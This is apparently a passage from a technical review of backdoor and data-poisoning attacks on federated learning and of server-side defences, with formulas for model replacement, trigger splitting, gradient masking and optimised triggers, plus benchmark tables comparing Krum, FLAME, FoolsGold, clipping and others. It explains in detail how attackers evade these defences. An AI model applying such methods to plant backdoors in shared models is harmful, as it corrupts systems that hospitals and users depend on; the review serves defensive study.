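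In *SPA*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) got a very different result when they ran ordinary data poisoning as a baseline for their own attack. One of their 100 clients was malicious, and the server picked it about ten times in 100 rounds. The final ASR was 67.0% on CIFAR-10, 71.3% on CIFAR-100 and 98.7% on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The server's learning rate probably explains part of the difference, but the triggers and the attackers' training also differed.

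Results from *BackFed*, a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences in one standard set-up, support this reading. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that a high server learning rate makes a fixed trigger take hold faster and fade faster once the attack stops, while a rate of 0.1 makes it slower to plant but longer-lasting. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

Non-IID data can help or hinder the attacker. In their 2018 experiments, Bagdasaryan and colleagues used features of ordinary photographs as triggers, such as green paint on a car, and only the attacker had images with them. They note that the shared model loses the backdoor faster if honest clients have similar images. They suspect that their "green cars" backdoor faded sooner than the striped-wall one because green cars are more like the honest clients' data. In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*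 (2019), Sun, Kairouz and colleagues therefore gave honest clients correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, which is a harder and more realistic test for a trigger that occurs naturally.

When several attackers work together, uneven data hinder them because their updates may point in different directions. Dao and colleagues saw this with two methods for making backdoors last, whose success depended on whether the malicious clients trained on a common dataset. Many earlier experiments gave malicious clients a common dataset.

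Zhu and colleagues varied how unevenly the data was divided by using a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter $\alpha$ gives very uneven class shares when it is small and nearly equal ones when it is large. The ASR of their attack on CIFAR-10 stayed between 99.4% and 100% for values of $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 1,000. Because the attack almost always succeeded, we can't learn much from these results about how uneven data affects weaker attacks.

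### Why any pattern can serve as a trigger

Horizontal learning makes it easy to choose a trigger. All the hospitals feed scans of the same format into the same network, so a white square in the corner covers the same pixels at every hospital. A network trained on clean scans may have no unit that responds to a white square, since no useful medical feature looks like one. But every layer of the network can change, so the malicious hospital's training can create such a unit, because responding to the square lowers the loss on the relabelled scans.

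The server then averages that unit's weights into the shared model and sends the model to all ten hospitals. A hospital with no stamped scans in its data still receives a detector for the stamp. If the feature extractor were frozen, the attacker could use only the features the extractor already detects.

### Scaling the update to escape dilution

Model replacement, the 2018 attack that scales up the malicious update, works best near convergence. The honest clients' updates then roughly cancel out, leaving only the attacker's term in the server's sum. To put a backdoored model $X$ in place of the shared one, the attacker submits

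$$\tilde{L} = \gamma\,(X - G^t) + G^t, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{\eta}$$

and the server computes $G^t + \frac{\eta}{n}\,\gamma\,(X - G^t) = X$. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, $\gamma$ was 100. One of ten hospitals under plain averaging would need a factor of 10.

A single such update brought the ASR to almost 100%, and it then gradually declined. With repeated attacks on CIFAR-10, an attacker controlling 1% of the clients did as well as a data-poisoning attacker controlling 20%. The second task was predicting the next word in Reddit posts, with each user as a client. Model replacement needed 0.01% of the users to make the model predict the attacker's word half of the time. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give two figures for the share data poisoning needed, 0.5% (400 of 80,000 users) in their introduction and 2.5% in their results.

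A defender can look for scaled updates by their size, or cap that size. Many later attacks described as data poisoning also scale the update, so their results are hard to compare with those of attacks in which the client only changes its data.

### Splitting the trigger among several clients

One such attack is the distributed backdoor attack, or DBA, described in *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020). The trigger is split into pieces, and each malicious client stamps only one piece on its own samples. The attacker applies the whole trigger at inference. *DBA* reported a stronger, longer-lasting and less conspicuous backdoor than a single attacker achieves with the whole trigger, and a survey by Nguyen and colleagues repeats that claim. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) notes that DBA also scales up the malicious updates.

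Comparing DBA with a single attacker changes two things, because DBA splits the trigger and also uses more attackers. In *SoK*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed nineteen studies of distributed backdoors and found none that compared a split trigger with the same number of attackers using the whole one. They ran this comparison with 100 clients, ten picked per round, and a trigger of four short bars. In the first version one client used all four bars, in the second four clients each used all four, and in the third four clients used one bar each.

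Using four attackers instead of one raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every run, with average increases of 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points depending on the dataset and network. Splitting the trigger among the four had a much smaller effect when training was tuned equally well for the split and whole triggers. When the trigger's bars were close together in a corner, as in the original DBA, the split trigger's ASR on CIFAR-10 was 9.6 to 16.5 points lower than the whole trigger's after 100 rounds without attackers.

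Lian and colleagues also approximated one of DBA's original settings, in which the attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 honest rounds, attackers using the split trigger retained 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker who injected once, much as DBA reported. Four attackers with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more. A single attacker who injected four times came within 6.1 points of those four, so most of DBA's advantage comes from the number of injections.

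Splitting did help when Lian and colleagues put one bar in each corner of the image. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, the split trigger was 16.6 points ahead of the whole one after 100 honest rounds. It was also ahead on greyscale CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. They added the corner tests after seeing the main results and ran each one five times, so the finding needs confirmation. They also can't tell whether the benefit comes from the distance between the bars or their position at the edge.

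When a model is trained on separate pieces of a trigger, an attacker can often activate the backdoor with just one piece. In the main experiment, the best single bar reached a median of 86% of the whole trigger's attack success rate, compared with 19% for models trained on the whole trigger. The shared extractor had learned several separate patterns.

*Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024) extended trigger splitting with a full-combination attack, which gives each malicious client a different combination of trigger pieces. With $k$ pieces this takes $2^k - 2$ clients, or 14 for four pieces. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, Lian and colleagues found that this allocation gained 9.1 points over giving all 14 clients the whole trigger, while going from one attacker to 14 had gained 58.2 points.

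With nine pieces, the attacker would need 510 clients. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this growth by spreading a sample of the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker has. It also positions the trigger separately in each image to bring the image's embedding as close as possible to those of the target class, then poisons the images whose gradients contribute most to the average backdoor gradient.

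With nine pieces, SADBA reportedly needs up to 98.2% fewer malicious clients, a reduction from 510 to 9, which is also the number DBA needs. This figure describes the minimum number of clients needed to run the attack, not how effective the attack is. The reported ASR gain over earlier methods averages 29.7%, but better data poisoning accounts for only part of it, because SADBA also scales its updates and adjusts each attacker's learning rate to keep the attackers synchronized.

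### Rare inputs and rarely used weights

Other attacks are designed to slow the erosion. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang et al., 2020) introduced edge-case backdoors, which need no stamp. The attacker collects inputs that honest clients hardly ever have and mislabels them. Zhang and colleagues describe examples in which the attacker labels photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as "truck" and sevens from a Swedish collection of handwritten digits as "1". The hospital could do the same with scans from a rare type of machine. Few honest samples resemble these inputs, so training on honest data does little to change how the model classifies them. But the backdoor is less general than one with a stamp, because it can't make the model classify an ordinary scan of a diseased patient as "healthy".

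Wang and colleagues also proved that, in general, a model robust to backdoors must be robust to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that an ordinary model misclassifies them. Adversarial robustness was still an unsolved problem, so they took the proof as a sign that complete protection against backdoors would be hard to achieve.

Neurotoxin, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, looks for rarely used weights. Most of the size of an honest gradient sits in a small number of weights. The attacker works out the last round's overall change from the models it receives, marks the weights that changed most, for example the top 1%, and sets its own gradient to zero there:

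$$\hat{g}_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } i \text{ is among the top } k\% \text{ of weights by honest change} \\ g_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A malicious client can mask its gradient so that the backdoor is carried by weights that honest clients' updates rarely change. This masking departs from the prescribed training, so the attack is also model poisoning, although the poisoned data can be the same as in a simpler attack.

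The main tests used next-word prediction on Reddit text. A backdoor's lifespan was defined as the number of rounds after the attack in which it still worked more than half of the time. In one test, Neurotoxin extended the lifespan from 11 rounds to 67. When the trigger was a single common word, the backdoor lasted 32 rounds with the ordinary attack and 122 with Neurotoxin.

Later studies were less favourable to Neurotoxin. Dao and colleagues report that the original experiments used the same dataset to train the backdoor and to test it. In the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, Neurotoxin reached an ASR of 63.8% on CIFAR-10, slightly below ordinary data poisoning, but they measured this at the end of the attack rather than after a long period of honest training. Lian and colleagues' version also did worse than a plain single attacker, but they caution that they adapted the method and may not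 have tuned it as well as the original.

### Triggers fitted to the model

An attacker can also change the trigger until the model responds to it. Earlier methods did this using only the malicious client's local model, and *A3FL* (2023) found that such triggers become much less effective on the shared model. According to Zhu and colleagues, A3FL accounts for honest clients' training by optimising the trigger to keep working even if the shared model is trained explicitly to unlearn it.

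Zhu and colleagues' own attack, SPA, combines an optimised trigger with a different way of planting the backdoor. Ordinary poisoning ties the trigger to a label, which tends to give triggered samples a cluster of their own in the space of embeddings. SPA instead pulls their embeddings towards those of the target class. Write $\phi$ for the feature extractor, $D_a$ for the attacker's samples, $D_t$ for those among them that belong to the target class, and $\delta$ for the trigger. The malicious client minimises

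$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{|D_a|\,|D_t|} \sum_{x \in D_a} \sum_{x' \in D_t} s\big(\phi(x + \delta),\, \phi(x')\big)$$

where $s$ is a distance between embeddings. A second term keeps the embeddings of clean samples close to those from the unpoisoned model, which protects main-task accuracy. The distance $s$ is a sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the embeddings onto random lines and compares how they spread out along each line.

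Before this step, the attacker searches for a pattern $\delta$ that already pushes the current shared model towards the target class without much changing the embeddings of target-class samples. SPA thus changes both the data and the training loss. With one malicious client among 100, it reached an ASR of 99.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 98.9% for A3FL and 67.0% for ordinary poisoning. Zhu and colleagues also report that it stayed effective for 1,000 rounds after the attacker left, whereas conventional backdoors typically fade after 100 to 200.

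It is hard to tell how much of this comes from the poisoning, because a pattern optimised against a model can fool it with no backdoor present. Dao and colleagues found that IBA, another attack with an optimised trigger, had an ASR as high as 60% on CIFAR-10 before the malicious clients had poisoned anything. Zhu and colleagues describe their own starting pattern as a "natural backdoor" of the shared model. Measuring what SPA's training adds would require applying the same pattern to a model that had never received a malicious update. Long survival is ambiguous too, because honest training doesn't remove a model's weakness to adversarial examples.

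### The attacks in a common test

The *BackFed* benchmark tests several of these triggers under the same procedure. Dao and colleagues gave the attacker 10% of the clients and picked clients at random. The malicious clients poisoned 20 of every 64 of their training samples. If all clients have equal amounts of data, about 3% of all samples are poisoned. The malicious clients didn't scale their updates. The attack started after the shared model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without an attack.

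The CIFAR-10 test had 100 clients, with ten taking part in each round. The test on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, had 3,550 clients, with 30 per round. The ASR below is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack. The lifespan is the number of rounds after the attack in which the ASR stayed above 50%, and 299 means it was still above 50% when the test ended.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: lifespan | FEMNIST: ASR | FEMNIST: lifespan |
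|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 58.2% | 263 | 65.2% | 48 |
| Split pattern (DBA) | 37.8% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Edge-case samples | 46.6% | 0 | 91.6% | 198 |
| A3FL | 96.9% | 299 | 60.1% | 40 |
| IBA | 100.0% | 299 | 97.6% | 299 |

The split trigger did worse than the whole one on both datasets. Dao and colleagues attribute this to random sampling, because the original DBA experiments put all the attackers into each round together. Experiments by Lian and colleagues suggest another possible cause for the near-total failure on FEMNIST, where the network was small. On small networks, their split trigger often failed to implant the backdoor when attackers made two passes over their data, but it usually succeeded with four or six.

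Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case backdoors generally last longer than fixed patterns, but their figures support this only for FEMNIST. On CIFAR-10, the edge-case backdoor's ASR never rose above 50.5%, so the backdoor's lifespan of zero reflects a weak attack more than rapid fading.

A3FL was clearly better than a fixed pattern on CIFAR-10 and slightly worse on FEMNIST, where small greyscale images leave less room to optimise a trigger. Dao and colleagues also found that A3FL's published code let the trigger push pixel values outside the possible range. Correcting this mistake made the attack considerably weaker. Zhu and colleagues followed the original implementations of the attacks they compared, so their figure of 98.9% for A3FL may be too high.

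### How many clients an attacker could control

Sun and colleagues observed that, without defences, an attack's success depends largely on the fraction of malicious clients. The 10% share used in *BackFed* would mean 355 of the 3,550 writers in FEMNIST. Zhang and colleagues assume that an attacker can compromise less than 1% of devices, citing Shejwalkar and colleagues, who mainly studied untargeted poisoning, which aims to lower a model's overall accuracy. Their doubts about whether poisoning works therefore do not apply to backdoors, but the estimate of how many devices an attacker could control is relevant to both kinds of attack.

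For a phone keyboard with a million users, 1% is 10,000 phones. An attacker might get that many through malware or fake accounts or, in Zhang and colleagues' example, by installing altered software on phones that a company gives its employees. The 20% that data poisoning needed on CIFAR-10 in 2018 would be 200,000 phones. The single malicious client in Zhu and colleagues' experiment was 1% of a federation of 100.

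An attacker who sends a small share of all updates can also take part unusually often while the attack lasts. In one of the Neurotoxin experiments, malicious devices sent 150 of 300,000 updates, or 1 in 2,000. But the attacker had one device among the 100 participants in each of 150 rounds, and so sent 1% of the updates during the attack. If an attacker controlled 1 in 2,000 devices and the server picked at random, a malicious device would take part about once every 20 rounds. Lian and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often malicious clients took part in each round, which most of the studies they examined leave out.

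A single dishonest hospital out of ten makes up 10% of the clients, and with so few clients the server may well include all of them in every round. Ordinary data poisoning is therefore more plausible among hospitals than on phones, while attacks that need many clients are less plausible. DBA with four pieces would need four of the ten hospitals to collude, and the full-combination attack would need more than ten.

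## Horizontal learning: defences at the point of aggregation

A server in horizontal learning receives only the clients' updates, so it can't search their data for stamped images. Most defences therefore change how the server combines those updates. Testing the shared model on clean data does little to reveal a backdoor. In *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026), four clients trained a fault detector together. Even with a backdoor, its scores on clean data stayed close to those of a baseline with only honest clients under every aggregation rule. The paper recommends testing on triggered inputs as well, but a server that doesn't know the trigger would have to guess it.

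### What secure aggregation hides

Even the individual updates may be out of the server's reach. Under secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. *A Survey of Secure Semantic Communications* (2025) describes protocols of this kind. Write $\Delta_i$ for client $i$'s update and $r_{ij}$ for the mask that clients $i$ and $j$ share. Client $i$ sends

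$$\tilde{\Delta}_i = \Delta_i + \sum_{j > i} r_{ij} - \sum_{j < i} r_{ji}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \sum_i \tilde{\Delta}_i = \sum_i \Delta_i$$

Each masked update looks like noise, and the masks cancel in the sum. If ten hospitals change one weight by a total of 0.5, the server can't determine whether each contributed 0.05 or one contributed the full 0.5.

This rules out any defence that compares updates with each other. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) calls it unclear whether robust aggregation rules can work with existing protocols, which mainly compute linear functions such as sums. The median, one such robust rule, isn't linear. In *BackFed*, Dao and colleagues assume that the server sees every update unencrypted, which most of the defences below also require.

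*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) mentions two methods that try to limit malicious clients while keeping individual updates private. PEAR weights clients by the similarities between their encrypted updates. FedGT borrows from group testing, which checks overlapping groups and identifies the member that the bad groups share. Smaller groups make a malicious client easier to find but reveal more about each member.

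*Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) reports that robust rules such as Krum and the median may make it easier for a curious client to reconstruct other clients' data than plain averaging does. The likely reason for Krum is that it builds each new model from one client's update, so anyone who compares two successive models sees that update without any others mixed in.

### Discarding outliers

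Trimmed mean treats each weight separately. The server sorts the clients' changes to that weight, discards the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and averages the rest. Suppose nine honest hospitals change a weight by amounts between −0.2 and 0.3, and the malicious one changes it by 5. With $k = 1$, the server discards the 5 and the −0.2. But if the malicious hospital merely trains on its stamped scans and changes the weight by 0.25, the server includes its value in the average. *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025) notes that such rules target attacks that stop a model from converging, not backdoors.

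Krum compares whole updates. The server assumes that at most $f$ of the $n$ updates are malicious and gives each update the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in N_i} \left\| \Delta_i - \Delta_j \right\|^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$. It adopts the update with the lowest score and ignores all the others. (Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.) The assumption is that honest updates lie close together and malicious ones lie apart.

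According to *Mingling with the Good to Backdoor Federated Learning* (Neves, 2025), Krum requires $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ is the number of malicious clients and $n$ the total. Ten hospitals could therefore tolerate three malicious ones, while a federation of four could tolerate none. Krum still cut the attack success rate (ASR) about fifteenfold in the four-client aircraft-engine study, so it can help even where its guarantee doesn't hold. Trimmed mean has little to offer with four clients, because removing the highest and lowest values leaves two, whose average is the median.

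### Capping the size of an update

Norm clipping shrinks any update that is longer than a limit $C$ and keeps its direction:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\|\Delta_i\|}\right)$$

Suppose ten clients compute updates of norm 1, and one of them boosts its own to norm 10, as in model replacement. Under plain averaging, the boosted update contributes $10/10 = 1.0$ to the average, measured by norm. Clipping updates to a maximum norm of $C = 1$ reduces this contribution to $1/10 = 0.1$, the same as each other client's. If the client only poisons its data and sends the resulting update of norm 1, clipping does not change it.

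Some servers also add random Gaussian noise to the averaged model to mask the small malicious change that gets through. The noise also harms performance on the main task, so servers can't add much of it.

### Comparing directions

FoolsGold looks for clients that resemble each other too much. The server keeps a running total $h_i$ of each client's updates to the output layer and compares the totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Before some rescaling, client $i$ gets the weight

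$$\alpha_i = 1 - \max_{j \neq i} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

FoolsGold assumes that clients working for one attacker share a goal, and so send more similar updates than honest clients with different data do. It gives less weight to clients with similar updates, so two accomplices with a similarity of 0.95 would each get a weight of 0.05. But a malicious hospital acting alone keeps a weight of 0.7 if its closest match has a similarity of 0.3, and two honest hospitals with similar patients may get less than that.

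FLAME makes nearly the opposite bet, that honest updates are in the majority and point roughly the same way. It works in three steps:

1. The server measures the cosine distance between every two updates, runs a clustering algorithm on the distances, and keeps only the majority cluster.
2. It clips the remaining updates at the round's median norm.
3. It averages them and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to that median.

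Honest updates shrink as a model converges, so a fixed limit that suits early rounds is too loose later. The median update size shrinks too, so using it as the limit avoids having to choose one by hand. In the example with one boosted update, the median is 1, which is the right limit.

### Asking the clients to look

CrowdGuard relies on real data, which the server lacks, so the clients in a round evaluate the submitted models, as Neves describes. Each client runs its own samples through the models, records the layer outputs, and measures how far they are from those of the current shared model. Statistical tests on these distances then identify suspicious models.

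The method assumes that a backdoor detectably alters the hidden layers even when no input carries the trigger, and that most of the inspecting clients report honestly. It also exposes each client's model to inspection, which secure aggregation prevents.

### Certified robustness

All of these rules are heuristics. In 2021, Xie, Chen and colleagues proposed certifiably robust federated learning (CRFL), which aims for a provable guarantee. After each aggregation, the server clips the norm of the whole model and adds Gaussian noise. At inference, many noisy copies of the final model vote on each input. A small shift in the weights changes few votes, so one can calculate how much influence the attackers would need before the winning class could change. If the attack stays below that bound, the prediction is the same as it would have been with clean data.

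Whether an attack stays below the bound depends on how many clients are malicious, how many samples they poison and how large the trigger is. More noise raises the bound but lowers accuracy, so in practice the certificate covers weak attacks. Unlike the other defences here, CRFL needs only the aggregated model, so it can run on top of secure aggregation. Dao and colleagues list it among the methods that act after aggregation but report no results for it, and Neves doesn't test it.

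### Results from a common test

*BackFed* allows the most direct comparison, with the attack set-up described earlier and a fixed pattern as the stamp. In the table below, "sustained" means 300 rounds of data poisoning without scaling, and "boosted" means model replacement in a single round that all the malicious clients join. For the last column, Dao and colleagues trained separate models from scratch under each rule, with no attack.

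| Rule | CIFAR-10, sustained stamp: ASR | CIFAR-10, boosted stamp: ASR | FEMNIST, sustained stamp: ASR | FEMNIST, edge-case samples: ASR | FEMNIST: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 99.4% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 0.8% | 85.6% | 93.0% | 70.8% |
| Krum | 5.1% | 75.8% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 68.2% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 93.8% | 73.3% |
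| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 10.2% |

Norm clipping behaves as the arithmetic predicts. It wipes out the boosted attack and barely touches the sustained one.

Trimmed mean also stops the boosted attack, but the sustained stamp reached a higher ASR under trimmed mean than under plain averaging. On CIFAR-10 the backdoor also faded sooner, within 20 rounds compared with 263 under plain averaging. A high server learning rate also raises ASR and makes the backdoor fade sooner, so a difference in effective learning rate between the runs, rather than trimming, may explain both results.

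Krum nearly eliminates the sustained stamp backdoor. It fails against the boosted attack because the malicious updates lie close to each other, though far from the honest ones, so one of them can get the lowest score. It also fails against edge-case samples on FEMNIST.

FoolsGold did worse against the stamp trigger than no defence at all. It penalises clients whose updates are similar, but about 60% of the CIFAR-10 rounds with any malicious client had only one. Its clean accuracy of 10.2% was an even worse result. FoolsGold probably penalised honest writers because they all learn to recognise the same characters.

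A low ASR can also come from a model that has learned very little. The robust learning rate rule reverses the server's step on weights where too few clients agree on the direction. On FEMNIST, it reduced the sustained stamp attack's ASR to 0.2%, but the model's clean accuracy was 27.9%.

None of the rules in the table lowered the ASR of IBA, the attack with an optimised trigger, below 100% on CIFAR-10. IBA's trigger fooled the model up to 60% of the time even before any poisoning, so no aggregation rule could be expected to bring the ASR near zero.

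### Honest clients who look like outliers

A children's hospital may send unusual updates in every round, while most of the malicious hospital's scans are ordinary. This can badly mislead a filter, as FLAME's results on CIFAR-10 show. Dao and colleagues measured what share of the rejected updates were malicious, in rounds with at least one malicious client. Malicious clients send about 15% of the updates in such rounds on average, so rejecting updates at random would give a share of about 15%. Against the fixed stamp, only 4.1% of the updates FLAME rejected were malicious, and the ASR was 84.2%. The poisoned updates evidently lay closer to the majority than many honest ones did. FLAME's clean accuracy on FEMNIST was nonetheless 72.6%, close to that of plain averaging.

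Multi-Krum did much better on CIFAR-10, where 83% of the updates it rejected were malicious and the ASR fell to 12.2%. But Dao and colleagues gave it the exact number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have. On FEMNIST, where each client is a different writer, only 26.3% of the updates it rejected were malicious even with that number, and only 2.1% were when the attacker used edge-case samples.

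Other evaluations on non-IID data are just as uneven. In *FedBAP* (2025), average backdoor success ranged from 1.2% to 94.0% under Krum and from 0.6% to 100% under FLAME. In *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026) tested mostly model-poisoning attacks on CIFAR-10. Against an attack that concentrates the backdoor in a few layers, Multi-Krum rejected 50.8% of honest updates and accepted 57.0% of malicious ones, and the attack success rate (ASR) was practically 100%. Against DBA, which splits the trigger among malicious participants, FLAME left an ASR of 89.5% and a clean accuracy of 85.1% when four of ten participants were malicious.

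Their own defence, FedMAST, combines many measurements of an update with the client's history. They report that it kept the ASR at 1.5% on average over six attacks, with a clean accuracy of 94.8%. In the main runs, it started with a record of 50 attack-free rounds, which a new federation wouldn't have. The accuracy is also surprisingly high for a network of 0.27 million parameters, since Dao and colleagues' much larger network reached 74.0% on the same dataset.

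FedMAST's wrongful rejections were concentrated among a few clients. Five clients sent 6.5% of the honest updates but accounted for a third of the wrongful rejections, and the server rejected 69.2% of their updates. In a related test, the clients that the server kept rejecting had a fairly typical mix of classes, so a hospital couldn't easily predict that the server would exclude it.

### Attackers who stay within the accepted bounds

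Nguyen and colleagues' 2023 survey warned that most defences are designed for known attacks, and that an attacker who knows the defence can get round it. This had already happened with untargeted poisoning. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2019 attack that got past statistical rules and ruined a digit recogniser by controlling 15% of the clients.

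Neves did the same for backdoors and tested ten defences. The malicious clients kept their updates within the range of honest updates and built up the backdoor over 300 rounds. They did not stamp a trigger pattern on the inputs. In one test on CIFAR-10, the attacker wanted the model to classify all dogs as trucks. In another, the attacker wanted it to classify only Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. The table gives the attacker's peak success rate and the rate about 600 rounds after the attack ended.

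| Defence | Dogs: peak | Dogs: 600 rounds later | Southwest planes: peak | Southwest planes: 600 rounds later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | 96.6% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 95.9% |
| Clipping with noise | 97.0% | 55.0% | 100.0% | 94.1% |
| Krum | 94.2% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Multi-Krum | 80.6% | 8.2% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| FLAME | 88.6% | 13.1% | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| FoolsGold | 90.4% | 59.8% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
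| CrowdGuard | 96.0% | 27.9% | 100.0% | 84.7% |

Clipping with added noise performed practically the same as clipping alone. CrowdGuard's inspectors had little to detect, because the poisoned images looked natural and most of the attacker's training samples were correctly labelled. Honest clients have many images of dogs, so the backdoor involving dogs faded, while the one involving rare planes hardly did.

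These tests favour the attacker. Three of the ten participants in every attack round were malicious. With random selection, an attacker would need to control about 300 of the 1,000 clients to average that many. Making the model misclassify every dog also lowers clean accuracy by up to a tenth, which an operator would notice.

Filtering can even make an attack stronger. FreqFed, another defence that Neves tested, clusters updates after a frequency transform. Against ordinary model replacement, it removed every malicious update in all but one of 300 rounds. In that round it accepted all three malicious updates and rejected every honest one. With no honest updates to dilute the malicious ones, the attackers replaced almost the whole model.

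Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*, describe all such defences as boundaries around acceptable updates. Some defences exclude updates that fall outside the boundary, and others give them less weight. Their attack stays inside the boundary and lets small deviations add up over many rounds. It is untargeted, so its results don't measure backdoors. On CIFAR-10 it raised the error to 90%, no better than guessing among ten classes, under both trimmed mean and FoolsGold. FLAME held the error to 17.9%, although an older attack raised it to 76.5%. FLAME can resist this attack and still let in a data-poisoning backdoor, because a backdoor may need only a small shift in the model's weights rather than the large one needed to ruin the model.

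### Few institutions or many devices

For ten hospitals that all take part in every round, the evidence favours Krum or Multi-Krum against a stamped trigger. The server has to guess the number of attackers, but one or two is a reasonable guess for ten known institutions. Multi-Krum is better if the hospitals' patients differ, since Krum uses only one hospital's update per round and might never pick a children's hospital. CrowdGuard is also practical at this scale, because every hospital has the data and computers to inspect models. FoolsGold makes little sense if the main worry is one dishonest hospital. The hospitals would have to give up ordinary secure aggregation to use any of these defences.

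For a million phones, norm clipping is the most practical choice. It lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points on FEMNIST and stops a handful of phones from replacing the model in one round. Against gradual data poisoning, the server must still rely on dilution, which helps only while the attacker controls a very small share of the phones. Under secure aggregation, the server can't check the norms. Each phone would have to clip its own update and prove cryptographically that it had done so, since a malicious phone would otherwise skip the step.

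## Vertical learning: triggers in one party's share of the features

A passive party in vertical learning can put a trigger only in its own share of each sample, whereas a malicious hospital in horizontal learning can put one anywhere in a scan. If the wearables firm puts a trigger in a high-risk applicant's activity record, the insurer's top model also receives an embedding that the hospital computed honestly from the same person's health record. That embedding supports refusing the applicant, so the trigger has to outweigh it.

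But the firm takes part in every prediction, so it can insert the trigger itself for the applicants it chooses and behave honestly the rest of the time.

### The attacker's objective

Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, adapt the two-part backdoor objective to vertical learning. Let $x_i$ be the attacker's share of sample $i$, $G$ its bottom model, $H_i$ the other parties' embeddings, $M$ the top model, $\delta$ the trigger and $t$ the target class. Leaving out a term that keeps the weights small, the objective is

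$$\min_\theta \sum_i \ell\big(M(H_i, G(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \sum_i \ell\big(M(H_i, G(x_i + \delta)),\, t\big)$$

The honest embeddings $H_i$ are the same for clean samples (the first sum) and triggered ones (the second).

A passive party can't add the second sum by relabelling samples. But if a sample already belongs to the target class, $y_i = t$, so the active party's ordinary training minimises that sample's term in the second sum. Most attacks therefore first infer labels, then put the trigger on samples from the target class.

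In the samples the attacker poisons, the honest parties' embeddings also indicate the target class. At inference they will indicate some other class, and the top model was never trained on the trigger combined with such embeddings.

### Triggers in the input and triggers in the embedding

The attacker can put the trigger in its raw data or in the vector it sends:

$$H_A = G(x_A + \delta) \qquad \text{or} \qquad H_A = G(x_A) + e$$

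An input trigger $\delta$ might be an odd pattern in a heart-rate trace. Its effect depends on the bottom model, but the attacker owns that model and can train it to respond strongly. A customer who knew the pattern could also produce it, and the firm's software would pass it on without anyone at the firm acting dishonestly at inference.

To use an embedding trigger $e$, the firm leaves its records unchanged and tampers with the messages it sends to the insurer. Only someone who controls those messages can activate the backdoor, but they can choose any vector of any size. This makes an embedding trigger closer to model poisoning in horizontal learning than to a white square on a scan.

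### How much the attacker must contribute

A small linear top model makes the contest between the parties easy to calculate. Suppose the insurer accepts an applicant when the score

$$s = \sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k^{\top} H_k$$

is positive, where $v_k$ holds the top model's weights for party $k$'s embedding. Let each party's embedding contribute $+2$ for a typical good risk and $-2$ for a typical bad one. (These numbers are invented.)

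With two parties, the hospital and the wearables firm, a bad risk scores $-4$. If the firm sends the embedding of a good risk instead, the score is $-2 + 2 = 0$, a tie. To break the tie, the firm must scale up that embedding so that it contributes slightly more than 2. If the firm keeps the applicant's real embedding and adds a trigger to it, the trigger must contribute more than 4, because it also has to cancel the firm's own $-2$.

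With sixteen parties, the fifteen honest ones contribute a total of $-30$, so the firm must contribute more than 30, which is fifteen times its contribution for a typical good risk. The ratio is the same if the parties have divided the same information more finely. If each honest party contributes only $-0.25$, their total is $-3.75$, and the firm must still exceed fifteen times its usual contribution. In general, one attacker among $K$ equal parties must multiply its usual contribution by more than $K-1$, and $m$ cooperating attackers must each multiply theirs by more than $(K-m)/m$.

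The attacker can also try to increase $v_A$, the weight the top model gives to the attacker's embedding, so that a smaller vector is enough. Much of what attackers do during training serves this purpose.

Federations with sixteen parties are probably rare among companies. In their survey of vertical learning, Liu and colleagues describe the typical federation as having a limited number of organisations, and Xuan and colleagues say that most real systems have two parties.

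### Teaching the top model to rely on the trigger

Unless otherwise stated, the figures below come from the researchers who proposed each attack. Most are from experiments that split each image among the parties. Two halves of a photograph are about equally informative, which may not be true of the data held by an insurer's real partners.

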